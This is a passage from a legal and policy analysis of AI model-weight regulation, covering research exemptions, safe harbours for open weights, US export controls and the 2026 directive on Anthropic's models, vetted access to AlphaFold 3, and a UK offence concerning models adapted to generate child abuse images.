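A broad research exemption would also defeat one of the bill's main aims. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues say this would let CAISI in effect ban fully automated AI research. A company could hardly be exempt from such a limit because it was doing research, since the limit applies to research. A broad exemption would cause the same problem in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, as its title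 suggests, is meant to stop companies from creating superintelligent systems, not just from selling them.

### A safe harbour for open weights

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet conditions set in advance. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one for open weights. It starts from the claim that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of models that people can download and modify. If legal risk discourages American companies from publishing weights, researchers and businesses can still download Chinese models, whose developers US law can hardly reach.

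Slater (2026) gives another reason for protection in *Supporting Openness & Safety*: a developer's duties should match what it knows and controls. Many proposals assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and supervises its use. Someone who publishes weights can't monitor every copy, so a duty to do so would amount to a ban on publishing. SB 1047's broad definition of derivatives raised this worry, even though the bill didn't require developers to shut down other people's copies.

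Slater's main example is a 2025 California law on operating systems, which requires providers to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain open-source systems couldn't easily comply, because those systems often have no user accounts. Legislators then excluded anyone who distributes the software under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. An official can check this by reading the licence, without asking why anyone wants the software.

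The same wording would be a poor fit for AI models. It would exempt the developers who give strangers the most freedom, regardless of what their models can do. It would also leave unclear whether the exemption covers models released under research-only licences such as LLaMA's, which grant those freedoms only for research.

Slater does not want to exempt models just for being open, because a developer has full control until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can test the model, filter the training data, delay the release or keep the weights private. A safe harbour that covered careless releases would remove a reason to take precautions while they can still work. The SAFE AI Act would do the opposite of a safe harbour by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

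The argument about China is weakest for the most advanced models, which are also the ones frontier laws are meant to cover. If a Chinese open-weight model can already do everything a new American one can, publishing the American model adds little risk. But if the American model is considerably more capable, it gives people abilities they could not have downloaded before.

A conditional safe harbour would answer much of this criticism. It could protect a developer from liability for what strangers do later if the developer had tested the model before release, including versions fine-tuned for harm, and published the results. SB 1047 required developers to plan for such tests. A regulator could check the test records without judging anyone's purpose, and a computing threshold could spare small academic projects the expense. But someone harmed by a stranger's copy might then have nobody to sue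 except the stranger, who may be impossible to find.

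## US export controls and published weights

Under US export controls, a company may need a government licence to email unpublished weights to one foreign laboratory, but it generally doesn't need one to post the same file publicly. This is almost the reverse of California's rule, where a company must publish a report if it posts a frontier model's weights, but not if it sends them to a few evaluators.

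Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules on moving goods, technology and information across borders. The Export Administration Regulations matter most for AI, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations cover everything in the United States, US-made items anywhere and some foreign products made with US technology. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

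An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee on a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as an export (a "deemed export") to the employee's home country. Weights probably count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes this view and quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls weights "the actual technology item itself".

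### The exclusion for published information

The regulations don't cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website meets this condition. The developer doesn't have to ask BIS first, and its reasons for publishing don't matter, so a company that hopes to sell consulting services can post its weights as freely as a professor can. An official can check the condition by visiting the download page.

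Once the weights are public, the regulations no longer cover them, so the developer can also send the file privately to a foreign laboratory. The regulations do cover unpublished derivative models, so if a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private, sending that version abroad is an export.

Weights released under a research-only licence probably don't qualify for the exclusion. Meta's first LLaMA licence let people pass on copies only for non-commercial research, which is a restriction on further dissemination. The leak of LLaMA's weights makes that case harder to decide, because the regulation doesn't specify who must have made the file available. It is also uncertain whether weights under RAIL licences qualify, because anyone who shares the model has to pass on its list of forbidden uses.

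BIS has made two exceptions. Some encryption software remains covered after publication unless it meets further conditions. Computer files for making guns also remain covered if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. BIS could add another exception for weights, but that would raise the free-speech objections discussed below.

### The exclusion for fundamental research

Another exclusion covers technology that comes from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Both companies and universities can qualify. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

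A laboratory can therefore share a new model with its foreign students before the paper comes out. The US exemption applies only if the laboratory intends to publish the weights, whereas a university in the EU may lose its research exemption by publishing them.

An inspector can check part of this test by reading documents, though intentions are hard to prove. If a contract lets the sponsor block publication, the exclusion doesn't apply. The sponsor may review a paper to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information without affecting the exclusion. If a laboratory later decides to keep the weights private, the regulations apply from then on, though its foreign colleagues may already have copies.

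The exclusion applies to the results of research. BIS states that the exclusion doesn't apply to controlled technology released for use in fundamental research. A US company that sends its unpublished model to a professor in Brazil therefore can't rely on the professor's scientific purpose to qualify for the exclusion.

For a single file of unclassified weights made in the United States, the rules work out roughly as follows:

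| What the developer does | Do the regulations cover it? |
|---|---|
| Posts the weights for anyone to download and share | No |
| Sends unpublished weights to one foreign laboratory | Yes, as an export |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign employee on a temporary visa in the United States | Yes, as a deemed export |
| Sends them to a foreign co-author, intending to release them with the paper | Probably not |
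| Releases them under a research-only licence | Probably |
| Stores them abroad with approved end-to-end encryption, outside arms-embargoed countries | This doesn't count as an export |

In the rows marked "yes", the developer may or may not need a licence.

### What an exporter knows

For most covered weights, whether an exporter needs a licence now depends largely on the recipient and the use. BIS restricts exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and for certain military purposes. One of these rules, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 744.22*, concerns military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Exporters need a licence for any covered item if they have "knowledge" that it is intended, even partly, for such use.

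A research exemption requires a developer to show a good purpose, while the end-use rules let an export go ahead unless the exporter has reason to suspect a bad purpose.

BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, as well as certainty. It infers that awareness if a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, the standard is aimed at wilful blindness. US anti-bribery law uses the same definition, for companies that avoid asking what their agents abroad do with the money. For example, if a laboratory in China names a military intelligence agency as a client on its website, a developer who plans to send it unpublished weights can't escape the rule by refusing to look at the website.

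A developer that posts its weights rarely has facts like these about any particular user. Suppose 3 million people download a model and, to invent a rate, one in a million wants it for military intelligence. The formula used for the LLaMA leak gives about a 95% chance that at least one of them does, so the developer can be fairly sure that somebody will misuse the model. But the chance that any particular downloader wants it for that purpose is only one in a million, which is far from a high probability.

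This rule applies only to items that the regulations cover, so it doesn't apply to published weights. If BIS made an exception and covered them, as it did with gun files, a regulator might argue that knowing about the group is enough for a violation. That would be hard to accept, because supplying almost any widely used product would then be a violation.

One set of rules can apply even to public weights, because it restricts what Americans do as well as what they export. A US engineer who helped a foreign missile programme adapt a public model could break those rules, even though anyone in the programme could have legally downloaded the weights.

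The knowledge standard gives developers a bad incentive to post a model's weights publicly rather than screen who gets them. If they admit only approved researchers and forbid redistribution, the regulations probably still cover the weights, and any application may contain a warning sign that they are expected to notice. Developers who post the weights publicly learn nothing about the users and don't have to. Meta's staff checked OPT-175B applications by hand, which was more careful than an open release but gave Meta more legal responsibility under the export rules.

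### The January 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some model weights on the export control list under the code 4E091. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) summarises the rule, which required a licence to send unpublished weights anywhere in the world if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. California and New York later chose the same threshold for their frontier laws.

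Companies based in 18 allied countries and partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could receive the weights without an individual licence if they met conditions such as secure storage. BIS would by default refuse licences for organisations based elsewhere. The rule also covered foreign models trained on advanced chips made with US technology, including fine-tuned versions.

The rule excluded open-weight models of any size. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since controlling them would have achieved little. One company could therefore free its competitors' closed models from control by publishing the weights of its own.

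King & Spalding link the focus on closed models to their history of being more advanced. Excluding open models had little effect at the time, because nobody knew of an open-weight model above 10^26 operations. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also suggests a political reason, the backlash against California's SB 1047, which had included open models. The exclusion also matched the existing one for published information, so BIS did not have to rewrite the existing exclusion.

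The company in the California example trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sent it to five evaluators. If one of them had been a Brazilian university, the 2025 rule would have required a licence that BIS was likely to refuse. The company could have avoided this requirement by posting the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone, including the university, could have downloaded them. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid a licence application, but the rule was stricter about sending the weights to one university than about publishing them, even though the private transfer would have been easier to supervise.

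Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule. In its press release, quoted in Harvard Law Review, the agency said the rule had "stifled American innovation".

The text stayed in the regulations much longer. In August 2026 Part 734 still contained the provision on foreign-made weights. BIS formally removed the text in November through a rule mainly about computer chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That rule says the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". For 18 months, someone who read only the regulations would have thought that exporting certain weights required a licence.

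### The June 2026 directive

After the 2025 rule was abandoned, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company directly that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The company then needs the licence whether or not it knows of any such use.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026. It required a licence for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), said that this included its own foreign employees and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*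 (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the government was worried about a possible way round the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It describes the directive as the first US export control on an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train it.

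Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The legal basis was weak. The department cited its rule on military intelligence, which names specific countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's main objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. A deemed export requires the release of technology, and a customer who types a question into Claude never sees the weights. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

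The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on a large number of another model's answers. Anthropic has complained of foreign laboratories doing this. But programmers can also partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. This argument is less convincing because Anthropic had sold access to the models and kept the weights private.

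The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. On 30 June, Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls, according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Even though Anthropic hosted the models, it couldn't tell which users it had to block. An internet address suggests a person's location but not their citizenship, and a payment card doesn't prove citizenship either.

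With more time, Anthropic could have asked for passports, as banks do, but a strict rule would still leave little room for mistakes. Suppose a service has a million users, 400,000 of them foreign, and its check catches 99% of the foreigners (again, invented figures). It would still admit 4,000 people whose access needed a licence. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls to evaluate users' nationality. A research exemption would require a harder check, because no official document shows why someone wants to use a model.

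The directive also affected research inside the company. Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that such a ban locks out most engineers at leading US laboratories, where up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. They probably overestimate the number locked out, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban didn't cover. But the ban made no exception for the others, even those working on the safeguards that had worried the government.

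The administration has been more lenient with US open-weight models, which its testing framework reportedly leaves out (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

### Where controls can still work

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that everyone has to pass through and a government can supervise.

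An obvious time to apply export controls is just before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a licence to publish certain weights, or let developers post them only with precautions. Its rules for some encryption software already include such precautions. A website offering the software must check whether a foreign request comes from a government internet address, and everyone who downloads it must confirm that it isn't for a government. These checks would stop an honest official, but a dishonest one could use a home connection and give a false confirmation. Like a signed declaration of research use, the confirmation relies on the person's honesty.

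Just Security makes a similar objection to controls on open models. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights, which would end open access, and a foreign buyer could still use an intermediary or steal the file. The article proposes that developers assess each model's risks and limit the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA, would have banned exports of any AI model to China, including open ones. Developers can't reliably exclude one country from a public download, so such a ban would in practice prevent them from publishing weights at all.

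Controls on computing hardware are more promising than controls on weights, at least for the largest models, because people can't copy the chips needed to run them. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

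That rule has its own purpose-based exemption, for systems that recommend products to online shoppers or posts to social media users. The same chips could train a military model, but the data centre's operator can keep checking what a customer is doing and cut it off if it has lied. This makes the exemption more practical than one for published weights.

Hardware controls do not stop small models from running on ordinary computers, and US rules on publishing have little effect on weights from abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. They believe that US restrictions encouraged the shift, and cite as evidence that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the Anthropic directive.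 Z.ai may have timed the release to take advantage of the news, but it almost certainly trained the model before the directive. An article in Just Security concludes more moderately that controls still cause real difficulty in areas such as chipmaking equipment but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open weights.

### Free speech and licences to publish

A rule requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they speak.

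Encryption is the closest precedent. In the 1990s, export rules required a licence to post encryption source code online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

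Weights are a harder case than source code, because programmers write and read source code, but nobody chose the billions of numbers in a model. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights for the same reason. The government could argue that weights work more like a machine part than a text. BIS already treats ready-to-print gun files this way, since loading the file into a machine is nearly all it takes to make the gun. The comparison is imperfect, because most of what a language model produces is text, and the scientists a research exemption is supposed to help do learn from examining weights directly.

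In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because researchers often publish weights with a paper, and a delay in licensing the weights could hold up the paper. Courts have long required such protections for film censorship. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt court ruling. The June directive would have been a poor model for licensing publication, since it took effect at once and didn't explain the danger.

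Supporters of licensing can answer that punishing harmful speech after publication, which courts usually prefer, can't retrieve published weights. This is their strongest argument, though it supports licensing only for models dangerous enough to justify it. Printed secrets can't be recalled either, yet in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

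Congress barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials", and Legion Legaltech argued that Anthropic's models qualify. But the export regulations rest on a different statute, which has no such limit. BIS can amend the exclusion for published information because it is only a regulation. Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion as an expression of First Amendment values.

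A licensing system with a research exemption might be harder to defend in court than one without. Officials would have to decide whose reasons for publishing were good enough, and could favour a university over a company or a critic that wanted to release the same file. A licence requirement based on a tested capability, such as helping people attack power grids, would avoid that judgement because it would apply equally to every publisher.

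## AlphaFold 3 and access for vetted researchers

Google DeepMind gives the weights of AlphaFold 3 only to people at non-commercial organisations who apply for them. Meta ran a similar process for LLaMA, which failed when somebody leaked the weights. Companies did not need a leak to get a model similar to AlphaFold 3. About six months after the first paper on AlphaFold 3, another group had trained one on public data and was giving it to companies as well as academics.

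AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other molecules, such as DNA and drugs, and how they fit together. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a good prediction can save chemists a lot of laboratory work.

### The server and the protest

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but did not release the code or the weights. Scientists could use the model only through AlphaFold Server, a free website that at first limited each user to ten requests a day. The limit later rose to 30, according to *Using AlphaFold 3 on O2*, a guide from Harvard Medical School Research Computing. The server handles fewer kinds of small molecule than the full model.

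The server's terms allow only non-commercial use. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, warns users not to train similar models on the server's predictions or feed them into docking or screening tools. Docking programs estimate how a candidate drug would attach to a protein, so the restriction rules out an obvious use in drug discovery.

These limits had a commercial purpose. *AlphaFold* (2024), an article on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, points out that Isomorphic Labs had already announced deals with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two companies probably would not have paid for a tool that everyone else could use for free. Google DeepMind was fairly open about this, saying that the server balanced research access against commercial interests.

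More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, complaining mainly that nobody could reproduce the results without the code and weights. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* quotes Roland Dunbrack, a reviewer of the paper, who called the lack of access "just a big step backwards" after AlphaFold 2. Dunbrack had told *Nature*'s editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and he never got to review the revised version. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, said scientists could not easily build on a model without its weights.

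Google DeepMind soon promised a release within six months, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a repost of a *Nature* news story. On 11 November 2024, Isomorphic Labs announced that the code and weights were available for academic use. Anyone could download the code, but academics had to request the weights.

### What applicants state and accept

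To request the *AlphaFold 3* weights, applicants fill in a short Google DeepMind form. They give their name, country, work email address and Google account, and the name, country and website of their non-commercial organisation. If the organisation has no website, they can link to another page that shows it exists, such as a LinkedIn profile. On the second page, according to a guide from Boston University, they state only whether they will share the weights with colleagues.

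Applicants for AlphaFold 3's weights don't have to describe a research project, though Meta asked for a description when it shared OPT-175B. Google aims to reply within two or three working days and can refuse anyone at its sole discretion.

Universities, non-profit organisations, news organisations and government bodies count as non-commercial, but the terms also restrict what their members may do with the weights. A university biologist may use the weights for academic research but not for a study on behalf of a drug company. Users must get the weights directly from Google and may share them only inside their own organisation.

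The rules on predictions are looser. Users may publish, share and adapt them if they mark any changes and give notice that Google's output terms still apply. But nobody may use the predictions commercially or train a similar model on them.

Google would struggle to enforce these output terms against outsiders. Once a journal publishes a predicted structure, a drug company's chemist can read it without agreeing to the terms, so they would not bind the chemist as a contract. Copyright in a list of computed coordinates seems at least as doubtful as copyright in weights.

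Even careful users have had trouble finding out what the terms allow. SuhasSrinivasan (2024), in *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?*, asked on GitHub whether the server's ban on docking also covered the downloadable version, whose terms don't mention docking. A second user asked the same question a month later, and one of the developers then replied that the team needed to consult its lawyers.

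Google avoided one of Meta's mistakes with LLaMA by including in each copy of the weights a unique identifier tied to the applicant's form. Google may keep the form and the download records to investigate violations. If someone posted the file online unaltered, Google could probably tell whose copy it was. The identifier would not help Google discover that an approved user was secretly working for a company.

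### How universities apply the terms

Many scientists run AlphaFold 3 on shared computing clusters, so each cluster's staff have to decide who may use the weights, and policies vary between clusters.

Boston University tells each user to request a personal copy of the model weights. The Ohio Supercomputer Center, in *AlphaFold 3*, stopped keeping a central copy in response to Google's terms, so it also tells users to request their own. Oregon State University, in *AlphaFold 3*, asks users to forward Google's approval email before staff give them access. Harvard Medical School has permission to host one copy for everyone, and users must fill in a form accepting Google's terms.

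A shared copy saves everyone time but makes the identifier less useful. If one of a hundred users managed to copy Harvard's file and leak it, Google could use the identifier to trace the leak to Harvard's request, but not to the user. Harvard would have to identify that person from its own records. The file is also small enough to move easily. Berkeley Lab's *AlphaFold 3 on Lawrencium* gives its size as about one gigabyte, smaller than many films.

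Clemson University tells its users in *AlphaFold3* that the weights are "now publicly available" and supplies the weights with the software, so nobody there has to apply. The claim that they are public is probably wrong, because Google DeepMind's GitHub page still required a request in June 2026, and Berkeley Lab was still sending users to the request form at the end of November.

When AlphaFold 3 starts, it displays a last reminder that anyone who doesn't accept the terms for the weights should cancel the run. *Alphafold3 on Biowulf*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, shows this notice in a sample session. People can ignore the notice, so it works about as well as the ones on public copies of LLaMA.

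### Reproductions under permissive licences

Google's terms cover its weights and their predictions, but don't prevent others from training a similar model. The *Nature* paper described AlphaFold 3's design in detail, and much of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures that anyone may use commercially. A group that started from the paper and the archive didn't need Google's weights or predictions, so it never had to accept the terms.

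Four reproductions are especially important:

| Model | Developer | First release | Licence | Accuracy reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, then Apache 2.0 | 77% on a test with small molecules, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | MIT | About level with AlphaFold 3 |
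| Protenix | ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok | Around the end of 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Version 1, from early 2026, ahead of AlphaFold 3 on several tests |
| OpenFold3 | The OpenFold consortium and AlQuraishi's laboratory | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | First version still behind AlphaFold 3 on some kinds of molecule |

Chai-1 came out two months before academics could request the weights of Google's AlphaFold 3. Its score comes from PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures in which a small molecule is attached to a protein. A prediction succeeds if it places the small molecule within about 2 ångströms (a fifth of a nanometre) of its measured position. A difference of one percentage point on this test is about four structures, too few to show that either model is better.

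Developers ran these comparisons themselves and could choose tests that suited their models. But drug companies' interest in the open models suggests they are good enough for commercial work. Five companies joined a project to train OpenFold3 on their private data before its official release, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. SandboxAQ said in a March 2026 announcement on Business Wire that it was also adopting OpenFold3. In the same announcement, the consortium acknowledged that OpenFold3, like other current methods, still has trouble predicting how antibodies attach to their targets.

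Work on these models continued through 2026. SBGrid's *Software Updates* (2026) lists a new version of OpenFold3 on 29 October and describes the model as competitive with the best open-source alternatives. Other scientists are building on the reproductions, including a Stanford laboratory and its partners, who based Nucleo, a model for RNA, on Protenix. Toolome's *Nucleo* lists the RNA model as open to commercial use.

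Newer open models include OpenBind-0, which is fully open source and came out in August (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). It came with 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, which scientists can use to test such models.

Google DeepMind has loosened its own terms only for the code. The GitHub page now gives the code's licence as Apache 2.0, although the request form still describes it as non-commercial. Under Apache 2.0, a company may use the code with weights it has trained itself.

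Restricting the weights gave Isomorphic Labs about a six-month lead over companies that wanted to run a comparable model themselves. A company that Google turns down today can download one of the reproductions instead, so the refusal is much less of an obstacle than it would have been in May 2024.

### Protecting a business and preventing misuse

AlphaFold 3's terms would be a poor way to prevent misuse. They exclude a drug company with strict safety procedures but can admit a university scientist who has none. Applicants don't have to state whether they work with dangerous pathogens.

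Substitutes also weaken a restriction meant to prevent misuse more than a commercial one. If some drug companies choose Boltz-1, Isomorphic Labs can still sell its services to others. But if a developer vets users to keep a dangerous capability from a few people, they need only one open model that has it. Özcan and colleagues describe this problem for advanced AI in general, where one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose tiers of access based on demonstrated safety, but these would work only if most developers of comparable models adopted them.

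Many of the riskier AI tools for biology are already open. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the highest category of concern about misuse, and 8 of those were fully open. Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI models, surveyed more than 360 biological models in 2025 and found that only about 3% had any safeguards.

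Many biological models do nothing dangerous and don't need safeguards, so the 3% figure is less worrying than it sounds. RAND's figure is more troubling because it concerns the tools that most need them. But it covers only 13 tools, so reclassifying two or three could change the percentage considerably. Vetting applicants for one of these tools would achieve little while similar ones remained open. Some developers instead remove data on dangerous viruses before training, a safeguard that doesn't depend on who downloads the model.

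### Vetting users of a hosted model

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic can give general users and approved organisations different access because it keeps the weights on its own servers.

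OpenAI has similar programmes called trusted access. The one for cybersecurity began in February 2026 and lets individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a whole team. Approved users get fewer refusals when they do defensive work, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data or make malware.

Google DeepMind has also moved towards hosting its models. It released the weights of AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how DNA sequences affect gene activity, under a licence it can revoke (Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*). On 11 November 2026 it released AlphaGenome 2 without the weights. According to Toolome's *AlphaGenome 2*, non-commercial users can send requests to Google's servers for free, while companies must use a private preview or Google Cloud.

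The developer of any of these models can start vetting an applicant by asking for an official identity document. This shows that the applicant is a real person and makes it harder for someone the developer has banned to return under another name. The developer can then check the institution, for example by emailing a link to a work address. Checking the project takes longer because someone has to read the research plan and decide whether it is plausible and needs the model. Applicants for AlphaFold 3 give their name and institution on a form but don't have to describe their project.

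A developer that hosts the model can keep checking on users after approving them. Solaiman and colleagues note that the developer can authenticate users, limit how many requests they make and block them at any time. It can also compare their requests with the project they described. Suppose a security firm gets access to test its own software, then starts asking how to break into a hospital's network. The developer can suspend the account and ask for an explanation. If the firm had its own copy of the weights, the developer would not see those requests.

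| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Weights sent to an approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity, institution and project | Before access and at any time afterwards | Before the download; later checks need the user's cooperation |
| Log activity | Requests and answers | The application and the download |
| Limit the amount of use | Yes | No |
| Strengthen safeguards | For all users at once | Only in copies it sends out later |
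| End access | By closing the account | By cancelling the licence, though the file still works |

Cancelling a licence still has some effect on an honest institution. A university that lost its right to use AlphaGenome would probably delete the weights, because it would not want a dispute with Google.

A hosted model's log records what someone asked for, but an attacker and a security tester may ask for the same thing. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that criminals can steal customers' access keys, so a request may not come from the approved person.

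Researchers also lose a lot when they depend on someone else's servers. Solaiman and colleagues mention that a developer can change a hosted model without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. They also worry about surveillance and about sending sensitive data to another company. Drug companies share the worry about sensitive data, and the five that joined the OpenFold3 project chose an arrangement that let them train a shared model while keeping their data secret.

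### Who is left out

Google's form requires applicants to belong to a non-commercial organisation, so unaffiliated researchers can't truthfully complete it. A biotech start-up doesn't qualify either, even if it is studying a neglected disease and has no product. Applicants have little recourse if Google refuses them. Boston University warns its scientists that it can't intervene, and that Google will reject them if they enter a university address in the field for a Google account, so they have to open a Gmail account first.

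Scientists at poorer institutions may get the weights and still be unable to use them. AlphaFold 3 needs at least an Nvidia A100, an expensive specialised chip, to run smoothly. The Asia Business Daily's *Nobel Chemistry Prize AlphaFold3 Released as Open Source* reports that such chips are scarce in South Korean university laboratories. For a laboratory without one, 30 free predictions a day on Google's server may be more useful than the weights. Hosted access can therefore help some scientists who could not use an open release.

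Google will accept a LinkedIn page, which helps small organisations that can't maintain a website. It also helps impostors, because almost anyone can make such a page.

A genuine affiliation is still weak evidence of how an applicant plans to use the model. Suppose 1,000 university scientists apply and 100 of them plan to do work for companies. All 1,000 have university email addresses, so checking the addresses doesn't identify the 100. The check does exclude people outside universities, but some of them want the model for real research.

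A condition based strictly on purpose has its own problems, because academic research often leads to a company. Wagen (2025) parodies such a condition with an imaginary protein model that is free for academic use but not for academic researchers in general. To use it, scientists must renounce all future commercial applications of their work. In the parody, every major US research institution bans the model because nobody can stop ideas from spreading around a university.

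A short description of the project would give Google better evidence than an email address, especially if a funder or collaborator could confirm it. Some independent researchers could provide that too. But Google's staff would have to read thousands of descriptions, which would be hard in two or three working days.

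## Authorised testing of models that can generate child abuse images

A drug company that Google refuses access to AlphaFold 3 can lawfully download a similar model. UK law is stricter about AI models made to generate child sexual abuse images. Parliament has voted to make possessing one a crime, with no general defence for research, but has let the government authorise particular people to carry out tests. Testers will need that authorisation in advance.

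### Why a safety test could be a crime

Creating, possessing or distributing child abuse images is illegal in the UK, even if AI generated them. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. A safety tester who asks an image generator for illegal material to test its safeguards has therefore created an illegal image if those safeguards fail. In a November 2025 memorandum to the UK Parliament, the government argued that developers could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that their fixes worked.

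The law also had a gap that helped offenders, because it banned AI-generated abuse images but not the models made to produce them. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes how offenders exploited this by fine-tuning ordinary models on abuse images and selling the results. It cites the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and gets it removed. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage increase in the factsheet implies that it found only 13 the year before. It has since reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

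### The new offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. It applies in England and Wales, and the next two sections create matching offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a file of weights and a hosted model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

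The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do. An ordinary image generator isn't made to generate child abuse images, even if people can misuse it that way, and the Home Office factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". But once somebody has adapted a copy for that purpose, possessing that copy is illegal, even for a researcher.

The Act gives a defence to people who received the model without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, and another to people who had no reason to suspect what it was. The intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom have defences for their official work. Anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime also has a defence.

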